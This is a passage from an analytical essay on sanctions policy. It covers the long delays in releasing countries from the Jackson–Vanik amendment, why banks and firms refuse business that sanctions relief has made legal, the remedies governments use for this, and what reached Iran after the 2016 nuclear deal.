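Russian leaders pressed for release mainly for the sake of status. They saw the amendment as a Cold War relic that ignored the changes in their country, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Ukraine's release in 2006 irked them greatly. Jackson–Vanik is good evidence that a legal penalty can stay in force after its target has met the condition for lifting it. But Russia had most of the economic benefit two years before the United States certified its compliance, so the case is much weaker evidence that a target can comply and receive nothing.

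### Why release took eighteen years

Congress could release countries from the amendment quickly when it wanted to. The dates below come from Pregelj and the Congressional Research Service.

| Country | Found fully compliant | Released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | May 1995 | November 1996 | 1.5 years |
| Hungary | October 1989 | April 1992 | 2.5 years |
| Kyrgyzstan | December 1997 | June 2000 | 2.5 years |
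| Georgia | June 1997 | December 2000 | 3.5 years |
| Armenia | June 1997 | January 2005 | 7.5 years |
| Ukraine | June 1997 | 2006 | About 9 years |
| Moldova | June 1997 | December 2012 | 15.5 years |
| Russia | September 1994 | December 2012 | 18 years |
| Kazakhstan | December 1997 | Not released | Nearly 29 years so far |

All nine countries had passed the same emigration test, so compliance cannot explain why some waited ten times as long as others. China traded under annual waivers from 1980 and received permanent normal tariffs in January 2002, though no president had ever found it fully compliant with the test.

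China's annual renewals also gave Congress a regular opportunity to raise complaints unrelated to emigration. After the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989, members introduced resolutions against China's waiver in every session from 1990 until China was released from the amendment. The House passed one in each of the first three years, but the Senate never did. Pregelj lists the reasons members gave, including forced labour, religious freedom, the trade deficit, nuclear proliferation and China's exchange rate. Opponents of Vietnam's waiver objected to the country's emigration policy, but they also cited its failure to account for missing American servicemen. A country that needed annual renewal could therefore let everyone leave and still face a campaign against its favourable tariff treatment the following summer.

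Congress let Russia's routine renewals pass, and other complaints mattered only when someone proposed releasing Russia permanently. Richard Perle, who had helped write the amendment as a member of Jackson's staff, criticised this at a 2011 briefing recorded in the Wilson Center's *Jackson-Vanik after Russia’s Accession to the WTO*. He said policymakers had found it convenient to keep Russia under the law as leverage. Perle had no wish to do Russia any favours, but the law applied to non-market economies that restricted emigration, and he called it "a corruption of the legislation" to pretend that Russia was still one.

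Even Perle did not want Congress to repeal the amendment outright. He thought some Russians would treat repeal as a symbolic victory, so he proposed releasing Russia from it but leaving the law on the books. The briefing took place just after protests over Russia's parliamentary election. Jane Harman, the centre's director, acknowledged that some people would think it the wrong moment to release Russia, though she disagreed. A government that waits to lift sanctions until it has no complaint against the target may wait for decades.

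Few American companies had much reason to lobby for repeal, also because importers paid normal tariffs on Russian goods and exporters could sell to Russia while the amendment still applied. Congress had no comparable quarrel with Moldova, but it had little to gain from acting on Moldova's case. Moldova's wait of more than fifteen years suggests that neglect can delay release almost as long as hostility.

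### How WTO entry changed the cost

Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 22 August 2012, after 19 years of negotiations. WTO members must give one another normal tariffs unconditionally, but under Jackson–Vanik the United States could offer Russia only conditional ones. The United States therefore invoked a rule that let it opt out of WTO relations with Russia. As a result, Russia did not have to extend many of its new commitments to American companies.

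In the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Russia-Moldova PNTR* (2012), John Kerry, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described the likely losses. Massachusetts exported $18.5 million of medical equipment to Russia in 2011. Russia had agreed to cut its average tariff on such equipment to 4.3 percent, and Kerry said the cut would benefit Chinese competitors but not Americans.

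His example probably overstates the problem. The Congressional Research Service points out that a 1992 agreement already required Russia to set tariffs on American goods no higher than those on other countries' goods. American companies had more reason to worry about Russia's other WTO commitments, which included opening its service markets and protecting intellectual property. Without full WTO relations, the United States could not have used the organisation's dispute procedure to enforce those commitments.

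Repeal would require the United States to give up almost nothing. Kerry told senators that it involved "no tariff changes, no market concessions", because Russian goods already entered at normal rates. This made repeal easy to defend as a measure for American exporters, but it also meant that Russia would gain little materially.

President Obama asked for a bill without conditions, but members of both parties insisted on attaching sanctions over the death in custody of Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian tax lawyer who had uncovered fraud involving officials and been held for 11 months without trial. The combined bill released Russia and Moldova from Jackson–Vanik and imposed visa bans and asset freezes on people involved in Magnitsky's detention, abuse or death, and on others responsible for grave human rights abuses. The House passed it 365 to 43 on 16 November 2012, and the Senate passed it 92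 to 4 on 6 December. Obama signed it on 14 December.

Senator Orrin Hatch, the senior Republican on the Finance Committee, called the Magnitsky provisions "an admirable replacement" for the amendment. The bill also required officials to report regularly on corruption, intellectual property and Russia's compliance with its WTO commitments, and to keep negotiating over food safety rules. Congress had moved its newer complaints out of an emigration law and into provisions written for them, much as Perle had suggested. The Magnitsky sanctions also applied to the people the United States held responsible, whereas Jackson–Vanik had applied to the whole country.

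The exchange looked less generous from Moscow. Russia had met the amendment's condition eighteen years earlier, but Congress lifted the restriction only in an act that also imposed the Magnitsky sanctions on Russians. Those sanctions may well have been justified, but a government deciding whether to comply with a US demand would notice that Congress lifted the old penalty when American exporters needed it to.

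The vote far exceeded the 60 that a repeal normally needs in the Senate, but few sanctioned states could hope for the same conditions. Exporters wanted the bill, human rights advocates got something in return, and the amendment's original supporters had dropped their objections. Kerry said that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, the National Conference on Soviet Jewry and the Israeli government all supported release from the amendment.

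### Russia since 2012 and the countries still waiting

Russia's permanent trade status lasted less than ten years. The United States suspended it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). The suspension shows that "permanent" in trade law means only that the status needs no periodic renewal. It had nothing to do with emigration, and the United States broke no promise to Russia by responding to an invasion.

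Russian officials still cite the amendment. In September 2026 President Trump signed the Graham Act, which provides for extra tariffs of up to 500 percent on Russian goods. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026) reports that he waived them shortly before they were due to take effect. Kommersant's *Медведев назвал «закон Грэма» системным русофобским актом* reports that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, nevertheless said Russians' grandchildren could be living under the act, as had happened with Jackson–Vanik. Medvedev has his own reasons for telling Russians that concessions are pointless, but the history of Jackson–Vanik makes his case easier to argue.

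The amendment still covers Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which have normal tariffs temporarily. It also covers Belarus, Cuba and North Korea, which do not have normal tariffs. Members of Congress have introduced bills to release Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan from the amendment since the early 2000s, but by the end of 2023 none had left committee. In November 2025 members introduced identical bills in both houses to give Central Asian countries normal tariffs permanently, according to The Astana Times' *US Congress Moves to Repeal Jackson-Vanik, Expand Trade with Central Asia*.

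Hardly anyone in Washington now defends applying the amendment to Central Asia. A Democratic congressman and a State Department official agreed at a House hearing that it was a relic, according to IANS's *US eyes Cold War trade repeal in Central Asia*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators, "We'd like to see it removed", according to The Times of Central Asia's *Washington Links TRIPP and Jackson-Vanik Repeal in Push Toward Central Asia* (2026). Yet in September 2026 an American lawmaker was still calling for Kazakhstan to be released from it, according to Kemelova's *US Lawmaker Urges End to Cold War-Era Trade Restrictions on Kazakhstan* (2026).

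Fakti.bg's *The US cannot lift trade restrictions with Kazakhstan imposed during the USSR* quotes Jeff Ehrlich, who heads the American Chamber of Commerce in Kazakhstan, as saying that almost nobody supports the law but that repeal has no "critical mass" in a Congress occupied with war and peace. Joining the WTO, as Tajikistan did in 2013 and Kazakhstan in 2015, has not been enough to change this. US exports to the two countries came to about $1.2 billion in 2022, roughly a ninth of US exports to Russia in 2012, so American exporters have less to lose from the delay than they did with Russia.

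New conditions have also appeared. Vecherny Bishkek's *США поддержат торговые преференции для Узбекистана после вступления в ВТО* reports that Representative Carol Miller described WTO entry as the key condition for releasing Uzbekistan, although the amendment covers only emigration. In 2020 two human rights groups wanted the State Department to stop certifying Tajikistan as compliant because the country's human rights record was getting worse. Their concern was serious, but acting on it would have made the emigration finding depend on Tajikistan's wider human rights record.

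It is uncertain how much the remaining countries lose from temporary status. The Times of Central Asia argues that it adds risk to mines, railways and power projects that companies plan over decades. The Congressional Research Service expects permanent status to have little short-term effect on trade, since these countries already pay normal tariffs. The stock of US direct investment was about $44 billion in Kazakhstan, $122 million in Tajikistan and $40 million in Uzbekistan. Conditional status did not stop companies from investing heavily in Kazakhstan, and since all three countries had it, something else must explain most of the difference.

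## Why banks and firms refuse business that has become legal

Russia paid normal US tariffs for twenty years under a law that Congress had not lifted. Iran had the opposite problem in 2016, when governments changed the law but much of the business did not follow. That May, US Secretary of State John Kerry met representatives of major European banks to promote opportunities in Iran. Few banks took them up, according to a lawyer who advises multinational companies on sanctions (Turner (2025), *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*).

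### What counts as overcompliance

A refusal is overcompliance if the transaction is legal for the firm, the firm would otherwise have wanted the business, and it refuses because it fears sanctions or their enforcement. The law professor Verdier (2023) uses a wider definition in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, which covers any firm that applies sanctions beyond what the law requires, whatever its motive.

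In one of the three forms of overcompliance Verdier describes, a firm refuses more kinds of business with a sanctioned party than the sanctions prohibit. In November 2020 the United States barred Americans from trading the shares of certain "Communist Chinese military companies", including the electronics maker Xiaomi. Turner reports that some firms also ended other business with the listed companies, though the ban did not require it.

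A firm may also refuse people whom sanctions do not target. Turner found an American payments company whose terms of service excluded 30 "sanctioned" countries and regions, although US law would have prohibited the service in only seven. It excluded all of Ethiopia, a country of 120 million people, where OFAC's list named three individuals and two entities. Finally, a firm may obey sanctions that do not bind it, as when a European bank drops a customer whom only the United States has sanctioned.

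Overcompliance is often hard to tell from obedience to restrictions that remain. In 2016 most European banks could lawfully handle a euro payment for Iranian goods. But according to Turner, some had settled earlier US cases by agreeing not to take on new "high-risk" business. If one of those banks refused the payment, it was keeping a legal commitment that sanctions relief had not removed. The same refusal by a bank with no such settlement would have been overcompliance.

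A bank that refuses business to avoid money-laundering risk can look the same from outside as one that refuses it because of sanctions. Suppose a bank turns away a charity that works in Afghanistan. Sanctions give it a reason to look for Taliban involvement, and anti-money-laundering rules give it a separate reason to look for terrorist financing. One test is whether the bank would serve the same charity in an equally risky country without sanctions, and it might well not. Turner quotes a report by congressional auditors in which US Treasury officials said that banks delay payments in all conflict and high-risk jurisdictions, even those with no US sanctions programme. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (de Koker and Casanovas, 2024) draws on a study which found that South African banks also designed overly conservative controls against money laundering.

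De-risking means dropping whole categories of customers or countries to avoid the risks of dealing with them. Sanctions, money-laundering rules and thin profits can all contribute to it, so a fall in the number of bank accounts open to a country does not by itself measure overcompliance.

Ordinary commercial caution is the third thing to separate out. By one count, more than 1,200 companies, including McDonald's and Hilton, left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Verdier thinks reputation drove many of these departures and includes them in his definition, but he accepts that the design of the sanctions did not cause them. Under the narrower definition, a restaurant chain that leaves because its customers are angry is making a commercial judgement, which a clearer sanctions rule would not reverse.

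### The bank's calculation

Verdier's simple model has a firm compare the benefit of a deal with the possible penalty, discounted by the chance of enforcement. With the cost of screening written separately, a bank accepts a deal only if

R − C > p × L

where R is the revenue from the deal, C is the cost of screening it, p is the chance of a penalty and L is the size of that penalty. An insurer or a chip supplier could do the same sum.

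Take an illustrative deal that brings in $20 million (R), costs $5 million to screen (C) and carries a possible penalty of $9 billion (L). The bank has $15 million left after screening, so it refuses once the probability of the penalty (p) passes about 0.17 percent, or roughly one chance in 600. A lawyer who was 99.5 percent sure that the deal was safe would still have to advise against it. At a p of 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is $9 million and the bank comes out $6 million ahead on average. At 0.3 percent, the expected penalty is $27 million and the bank loses $12 million on average.

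The figure for L is close to what the French bank BNP Paribas paid in 2014. The bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate US sanctions and agreed to forfeit more than $8.8 billion and pay a $140 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. At sentencing, the department called this the largest financial penalty ever imposed in a criminal case.

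BNP systematically disguised more than $190 billion of transactions with clients from Iran, Sudan and Cuba, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches*. That is nothing like an honest mistake on a newly legal deal. The U.S. Department of Justice also attributed the size of the penalty to the bank's failure to cooperate.

Careless companies usually pay far less. In 2016 the Illinois firm PanAmerican Seed settled for $4.32 million after exporting flower seeds to Iran without a licence that OFAC would probably have granted. If L were $100 million, the bank in the example could accept any p below 15 percent. A bank that treats the $9 billion case as typical, when it is close to the worst that could happen, will refuse too much business.

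In 2017 a French banker told the Atlantic Council that his bank had stopped certain operations for fear of fines like BNP's. A German banker said it was easy to choose between huge interests in the United States and complicated, risky ones in Iran.

Even a bank that tries to obey the law cannot assume that p is zero. OFAC can fine a company without showing that it knew about the violation or intended it. US law also punishes anyone who causes a violation, so a foreign bank can be liable for sending a prohibited dollar payment to its correspondent in New York. Verdier describes foreign banks that removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages. The banks argued that their overseas offices had already checked the payments, and that they removed the names only to stop American filters from delaying the payments needlessly. The argument failed, and many paid large fines. A bank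 could reasonably conclude that trying to do all the business the law permits is itself dangerous.

A bank rarely knows p precisely. Suppose it thinks 0.05 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely. The average, 0.275 percent, is above the limit, so the bank refuses. If lawyers could settle the question, the bank would accept in the good case and earn $10.5 million after the expected penalty. Because the good case has a 50 percent chance, it would be worth paying up to half of that, $5.25 million, for the lawyers' answer. A bank would not spend much on legal research for a $2,000 transfer. Verdier argues that banks instead judge such payments by rough proxies, such as the customer's nationality.

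For small payments, the cost of checking (C) can be enough to make a bank refuse, whatever the probability of a penalty (p). In Turner's example of a charity in Afghanistan, the bank first spends weeks or months on questionnaires and research. Staff then screen every document against lists of names and check possible matches by hand. Senior managers have to approve the relationship, correspondent banks may ask questions, and auditors examine the business more often. If a transfer earns the bank $50 and costs $500 to check, the bank loses money even when there is no chance of a penalty. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking also named profitability as the primary factor.

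In July 2017 an Iranian parliamentary committee asked how small European banks could do business with Iran when large ones, under the same regulations, would not. The formula also helps answer this question. A small bank with little American business has much less to lose, so its L is lower. But according to the Atlantic Council, small banks could issue letters of credit of only $10 million to $20 million, while Iran's government wanted $50 billion a year in foreign investment.

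### What the formula leaves out

Besides fining BNP, US authorities restricted its access to dollars. They suspended its dollar clearing for selected business lines for a year and barred it from clearing dollars for other banks for two years. Longer or wider restrictions could cost an international bank more than the fine.

Lawsuits add a risk that OFAC does not control. American victims of terrorism can sue companies that knowingly gave substantial help to the attackers, and the law triples their damages. A bank that moves money for a country with ties to armed groups may worry about being sued even after the government lifts sanctions.

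Reputational risk can become a financial risk through a firm's own contracts. Turner reports that lenders often forbid borrowers to use a loan for any business involving a sanctions target, even when that business is legal. A company that signs such a clause could lose its financing for making a legal sale.

The formula also treats the bank as one decision-maker, when several people have to agree. Executives and compliance officers can be personally liable for failures, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *How to Think About Getting Foreign Firms Back into Iran*, and legal and compliance staff can veto a deal that the business side wants. The people who decide can therefore have good reasons to refuse a deal that would benefit the bank. A compliance officer, for example, may see little of the profit but would have to answer for a violation.

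Entering or re-entering a market also costs money, which gives firms a reason to wait and see whether the relief lasts. Suppose a firm has to spend $40 million to return and would then earn $15 million a year for ten years. If sanctions come back after the first year, it loses $25 million. If the odds of that are even, returning at once is worth $42.5 million on average. If the firm instead waits a year and returns only if the relief is still in place, it gives up the first year's income but avoids the loss, and its average gain rises to $47.5 million. The firm therefore does better to wait, even though returning at once would be profitable. It has less reason to wait if it expects rivals to take the best contracts.

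*Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) reports that companies regularly keep measures they adopted because of sanctions after the sanctions have ended. Changing an internal rule takes work and somebody has to approve it, while leaving it in place looks safe.

### Leaving and returning together

Many firms watch what others do. Bourse & Bazaar explains this with cascade theory, which the economist Timur Kuran developed, partly with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Each firm has a threshold, the share of firms that must already be in the market before it will enter.

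Suppose each of ten firms will enter a market only once a certain share of the ten has entered, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The firm with a threshold of zero enters as soon as the sanctions end, which puts 10 percent of the firms in the market. All the others need at least 20 percent, so no other firm follows.

Suppose one of the two firms with a threshold of 20 percent had a threshold of 10 percent instead. It would enter after the first firm, bringing the share to 20 percent and meeting the next firm's threshold. That firm's entry would meet the 30 percent threshold, and so on until nine of the ten were in. The last firm would stay out because its threshold is 100 percent, which could be reached only by counting its own entry. If new sanctions then raised the 30 percent threshold to 40, only three firms would enter. A small change for one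 firm can decide whether a country gets one foreign partner or nine, and a penalty on a few unrelated people can stop the process if it makes a firm that others are waiting for more cautious.

Departures can spread in the same way. Bourse & Bazaar argues that US fines on European banks between 2012 and 2014 changed how other firms saw the risk, even firms whose business was clearly legal. By 2016, 75 percent of major banks reported cutting back their correspondent relationships. Turner cites figures from the Bank for International Settlements showing that the number of correspondent accounts fell 20 percent from 2011 to 2018.

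The damage can reach countries that are not targets. Turner also cites a 2024 study of 17 European economies after 2014, when US authorities began to emphasise criminal prosecution of sanctions violations. Export growth fell by roughly 8 percentage points in countries where banks closed many correspondent accounts.

The cascade account is plausible but hard to confirm. The thresholds are invented numbers, and firms could also leave together because each reacted separately to the same fine. Better evidence would be firms returning soon after a competitor did, with no change in the law in between. If firms do follow one another, a government with a limited budget for encouraging trade can concentrate on the few whose entry would bring in others. Otherwise, it has to make entry worthwhile for each firm separately.

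### Iran, North Korea and Libya compared

Few scholars have studied what happens to a country's finances after sanctions end. In *The shadow of sanctions*, Raynor (2022) compares how financial firms reacted to sanctions relief for Iran (2010–2015), North Korea (2002–2007) and Libya (1996–2008). He uses process-tracing, which checks whether evidence from the sequence of events within a case fits each step of a proposed explanation. He expected the firms' response to depend on whether the sanctions were primary or secondary.

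He finds that in each case, firms' willingness to deal with the target after sanctions corresponded to whether the US Treasury had used blacklisting. He identifies reputational risk as the main mechanism. Banks fear material losses and damage to their reputations if they deal with a formerly sanctioned party.

In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts there. In 2007 the US government agreed that the money could be released to advance nuclear talks, but for months it could not find a commercial bank willing to carry the transfer. The payment finally went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank.

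Libya attracted business much more easily. The United States ended its trade embargo in 2004, after Libya gave up its weapons programmes, and within a year American oil companies were winning exploration rights there.

Three cases cannot isolate the effect of blacklisting, because the countries differed in other ways that affect the calculation. Libya had oil to sell, whereas Iran and North Korea offer global banks little revenue relative to the American market, according to ACTEC Foundation's *The Future of Financial Warfare*, a published lecture. For North Korea, a low R and a high L might explain the refusals without any separate effect of reputation. Revenue explains the contrast between Iran and Libya less well, since Iran has the larger economy and more oil. But the United States lifted its trade embargo on Libya and kept the one on Iran, which could also explain the contrast.

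The Treasury also chooses whom to blacklist, and if it picks the governments that banks already consider most dangerous, banks might avoid them even without the listing. Raynor's dissertation, *The Political Economy of Post-Sanction Reinvestment*, compares reputational risk with political risk and signals from governments, and finds that high reputational risk is strongly correlated with failed recovery. This correlation does not show whether the listing caused the failure or whether the dangers that kept firms away also led to the listing.

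### What each remedy changes

Governments that want trade to resume usually try to lower p, by telling firms more clearly what is safe.

| Remedy | Term it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Lowers p, and C where it saves legal work | The agency's freedom to change its mind |
| General licence | Lowers p for transactions that meet its terms | The cost of proving that they do |
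| Comfort letter | Lowers p for a particular plan or group of firms | Lawsuits, and the risk of a new policy |
| Dedicated payment channel | Lowers p, and L if a bank with little US business runs it | Screening, which may cost more than before |

None of these reduces the penalty that a large international bank could face. In the example with a p of 0.3 percent, the bank expects to lose $12 million. Free screening would save it $5 million, but it would still refuse because it would expect to lose $7 million. Guidance that halved p would turn the loss into a gain of $1.5 million, so a modest improvement in certainty can be enough. For a charity's small transfer, lowering the cost of checks matters more than lowering p, because the bank loses money on the checks even before it considers any penalty.

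Good guidance covers foreigners as well as Americans. In its guidance on Yemen, OFAC says that foreigners do not risk US sanctions for activity that an American could carry out without a specific licence, so a bank in Milan can judge its own exposure by the rules for Americans. OFAC has also published a summary of its humanitarian licences, meant to provide "greater consistency and clarity" (OFAC (2023)). The Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit groups, welcomed the extra guidance but objected that it lacked the "force of law" and the assurances that banks would need to stop de-risking.

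A general licence has more legal weight, but only for those who meet every condition. Turner quotes the licence for medical exports to Iran. The goods must count as medicine or medical devices under US law, the exporter must be among the companies covered, and the payment terms must comply with another regulation. The exporter must also ship within 12 months of signing the contract. An exporter that fails any of these conditions needs a specific licence.

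A comfort letter is a regulator's written assurance that it does not object to a described activity. In March 2024 OFAC sent one to the Bank of Israel after Israeli banks asked about new sanctions connected with violence in the West Bank. The letter confirmed that the banks could process certain humanitarian transactions for people under those sanctions, according to the law firm Willkie (2024). OFAC published the letter, so other banks could see the answer. A private letter to one company would do less to reassure its competitors.

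An OFAC letter also offers limited protection from other authorities. Verdier points out that US prosecutors can pursue sanctions cases under general laws on fraud and conspiracy.

A dedicated payment channel routes payments for approved trade through chosen banks under agreed checks. In October 2019 the US Treasury set out terms for one covering food, medicine and other humanitarian sales to Iran. But in the same guidance it accused Iran of using such trade to evade sanctions and told companies to investigate their customers extensively. Turner thought the guidance implied that a company could face sanctions for accidentally dealing with the wrong Iranian party. A channel like that may lower p for banks that join, but it raises C and could frighten everyone else.

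Other remedies would reduce the legal risk and costs that the usual ones leave in place. Turner suggests that OFAC fine companies over food, medicine and charity work only if they broke the rules wilfully, which would remove most of the risk from honest mistakes. Verdier suggests that governments could subsidise the checks on humanitarian payments. Bourse & Bazaar favours grants and loans to cover some of the entry costs of the first firms to return.

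A government can also forbid its companies from obeying another country's sanctions, as the European Union does with certain US measures on Cuba and Iran. Turner thinks such a ban makes firms consider the risks of withdrawal more carefully. But Verdier cites an argument that a firm that cannot admit to obeying US sanctions may leave the whole market and give another reason.

### The case for cautious banks

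*BNP Paribas agrees to pay nearly $9 billion to settle sanctions violations* (Smith, 2014) reports that the prosecution was "intended to send a message to other financial institutions". The Department of Justice said that banks considering violations of US sanctions "should think twice". This warning was about illegal business, but a fine that makes banks more careful with illegal payments will also make them more careful with legal ones that look similar.

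A UN expert on sanctions has called overcompliance "excessive avoidance of risk", according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Verdier disputes that it is necessarily excessive, even from the point of view of the government imposing the sanctions. Firms can pay for advice on their most valuable deals, so the ones they give up tend to be worth less. Governments such as Russia, Iran and North Korea organise evasion on a large scale, and precise rules would let them see exactly what they could do without penalty.

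Verdier also argues that blocking an innocent person's payment does nothing to stop money laundering. Sanctions, however, deliberately put economic pressure on many people who have done nothing wrong, so a bank that blocks more than the law requires may add to the pressure the sanctioning government wanted. He accepts that harm to third parties is a reason to make some transactions easier. He also suggests that agencies may keep rules vague partly because lawyers and compliance consultants profit from the vagueness.

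Vagueness was less of a problem when sanctions were broader. A former head of the National Foreign Trade Council, a US business lobby, recalls in CSIS's *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much* that earlier sanctions usually blocked whole categories of trade with a country. Firms overcomplied then too, but the rules were mostly clear. Targeted sanctions in principle spare more legitimate business, but they leave firms with more borderline cases to judge.

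Verdier's defence is much weaker once the sender has promised relief. A bank that refuses a legal payment while sanctions are in force may be helping the sender, but after the target has complied, the same refusal withholds part of what the sender offered in return. The argument about evasion still has some force if the sender lifts only some of its sanctions, since evaders could disguise banned trade as newly legal trade, but it has little if the sender lifts them all.

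Fear of enforcement also outlasts the legal prohibition. By the time Kerry met the European bankers, US agencies had collected more than $15 billion in sanctions penalties from financial institutions. Many companies still considered Iran high-risk while the primary sanctions remained.

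## Iran in 2016 and 2017, what was lifted and what arrived

By July 2016, six months after the main nuclear sanctions ended, Iran was exporting about as much oil as it had before 2012. But in October, no bank in London would open an account for the Iranian embassy. Oil buyers and banks were responding to the same sanctions relief, so Iran is a good case for studying why some kinds of business return and others do not.

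### The exchange on 16 January 2016

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed between Iran and Britain, France, Germany, the EU, China, Russia and the United States, lists what Iran had to do before the sanctions ended. Iran had to cut the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant to 5,060 and put the rest in storage, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor them. It had to stop enriching uranium at a second site, Fordow, and reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium to under 300 kilograms. At Arak, it had to remove the core vessel from an unfinished reactor and fill its openings with concrete so that nobody could use the vessel again.

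According to *One Year Out* (Bhandari and Schwartz, 2016), most experts expected this work to last until the spring or summer of 2016. President Hassan Rouhani's government finished it by mid-January, partly because early relief would help his supporters in the February parliamentary elections.

The other governments prepared the sanctions relief in advance. In October 2015 the US State Department issued waivers that would take effect once the Secretary of State confirmed that the IAEA had verified Iran's work. He did so on 16 January 2016, and the relief began that day. Iran therefore did not have to wait for a new political decision in Washington after dismantling its equipment.

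The main terms below come from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, including its *Annex II*, and the U.S. Treasury and State Departments' *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016).

| Authority | What it lifted | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | The provisions of seven resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme | Restrictions on arms, missiles and nuclear goods, and a procedure for restoring the old resolutions |
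| European Union | Bans on buying Iranian oil and gas, and most restrictions on payments, insurance, shipping and investment | Restrictions on arms, missiles and sensitive nuclear technology |
| United States | Secondary sanctions on banking, oil, insurance, shipping, cars, gold and metals | Primary sanctions, and sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights |

The American relief was the least permanent. The EU repealed most of its sanctions regulation but only suspended the political decision behind it. The United States revoked four executive orders and part of a fifth, but it only waived its sanctions statutes, leaving them on the books. It promised to seek their repeal, but not until October 2023 unless the IAEA concluded sooner that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use.

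### What the United States kept

American companies still could not trade with Iran, with three exceptions. The United States agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft, let the foreign subsidiaries of American companies do business in Iran, and allow imports of Iranian carpets and foods such as pistachios and caviar.

American banks also remained barred from clearing dollar payments for Iran. Until November 2008, the U-turn licence had let them clear payments that passed through the United States on the way from one foreign bank to another. OFAC confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) that it had not restored this licence.

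Foreign banks could handle dollars for Iran as long as no American bank took part. Suppose a refinery in Seoul and Iran's central bank had dollar accounts at the same Korean bank. The bank could settle the payment for a cargo of oil by lowering the refinery's balance and raising the central bank's. If Iran's account was at a different bank, the two banks would normally have settled the payment through an American bank in New York, which was illegal.

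OFAC removed more than 400 people and organisations from its sanctions lists, including Iran's central bank. But a separate order still required Americans to block the central bank's property. A German bank could open an account for the central bank in Frankfurt, but its New York branch would have had to freeze any of the central bank's money that arrived there.

More than 200 people and organisations linked to Iran stayed on the blocking list. They included four banks and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that also has a major role in Iran's economy. A foreign company could face secondary sanctions for significant business with any of them if it knew, or should have known, who they were. OFAC told companies that checking names against its list was "not necessarily sufficient". It also recommended caution in dealing with companies in which a listed person held a minority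 stake, though such dealings were not necessarily sanctionable.

### What reached Iran

Oil recovered best after sanctions were lifted. Amirkhizi (2016) reports in *America Still Has Iran Sanctions—And They're Hurting the Nuclear Deal* that exports fell from about 2.2 million barrels a day in December 2011 to 860,000 in September 2012, after sanctions had tightened. Bhandari and Schwartz report that production and exports were back at pre-2012 levels by July 2016. Exports had therefore risen by more than a million barrels a day from their 2012 low. Oil prices had fallen in the meantime, so revenue recovered less than sales volume.

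Amirkhizi, a former Iranian diplomat, also cites an IMF estimate that Iran's economy would grow by about 4.5 percent in the Iranian year that began in March 2016. Iran had hoped for 8 percent. The IMF made the estimate before the year ended, and a single growth rate does not separate oil from the rest of the economy. When oil exports resume, an economy can grow quickly while most households notice little change. In a July 2016 poll for the University of Maryland, 74 percent of Iranians said their economic lives had not improved at all since the deal.

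The value of Iran's recovered assets is harder to establish. Sanctions had restricted how Iran could use oil revenue held in foreign banks, and the United States lifted those restrictions on 16 January. Critics of the deal had warned of a $100 billion windfall, and Iranians had hoped for one. Bhandari and Schwartz write that by July the Obama administration put the actual gain at just a few billion dollars, and Iranian banking officials said they had received "almost nothing". Both had reason to give a low figure, since the administration faced critics who thought Iran had gained too much and Iranian officials wanted further concessions. US officials also pointed to Iran's growing access to its reserves as evidence that the relief was working.

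Some of the money was accessible but hard to convert. Amirkhizi writes that Iran had trouble getting its funds from foreign banks in dollars. In the autumn of 2016 the State Department considered briefly lifting the rules to let the transfers through, but the plan leaked and the administration dropped it.

Foreign investment lagged well behind oil. In mid-2016 Iran was struggling to attract investors because foreign banks feared penalties under the remaining US sanctions. An executive at a major Iranian construction company told Bloomberg that he did not expect any big banks to come within five years without Western help.

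Iran's banks regained many small foreign partners but few large ones. The governor of Iran's central bank announced in June 2016 that 200 small banks had reopened correspondent relationships, according to the Washington Institute's *One Year Post-JCPOA, Not Post-Sanctions* (2016). This was his own count, and a correspondent relationship can exist without carrying much business. According to Amirkhizi, small banks also had neither the means nor the experience to finance big projects.

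Aircraft sales took longest to get through the US government. Airbus needed US permission, as Boeing did, because US rules cover foreign goods with 10 percent or more controlled American content. Approval of the first sales took nearly eight months, even though they were a cornerstone of the agreement, according to Crisis Group's *Effective Sanctions Relief on Iran for Sanctions’ Sake* (2016). The United States had promised to license the planes, but Iran still needed financing, which nobody had promised and which Amirkhizi says only major international banks could provide. Weakness in banking therefore held back relief in other industries too.

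### What banks did and said

On 4 February 2016, within weeks of the sanctions relief, Iranian Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif told an audience in London that Iran needed "clear, precise assurances" that banks could do business with it. *How International Anti-Money Laundering Norms Are Frustrating Iran Sanctions Relief* (Stein, 2016) recounts that in May John Kerry urged European companies to "not use the United States as an excuse" if they did not want to do business in Iran. In July, US Treasury officials were due to meet Iran's central bank and global banks in London to discuss the remaining restrictions.

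HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, answered Kerry publicly in the Wall Street Journal, writing that HSBC had "no intention of doing any new business involving Iran". He called it very odd for Washington to push foreign banks to do what was still illegal for American ones. He argued that even if governments lifted sanctions, a bank would still be held accountable if it managed its own risks badly.

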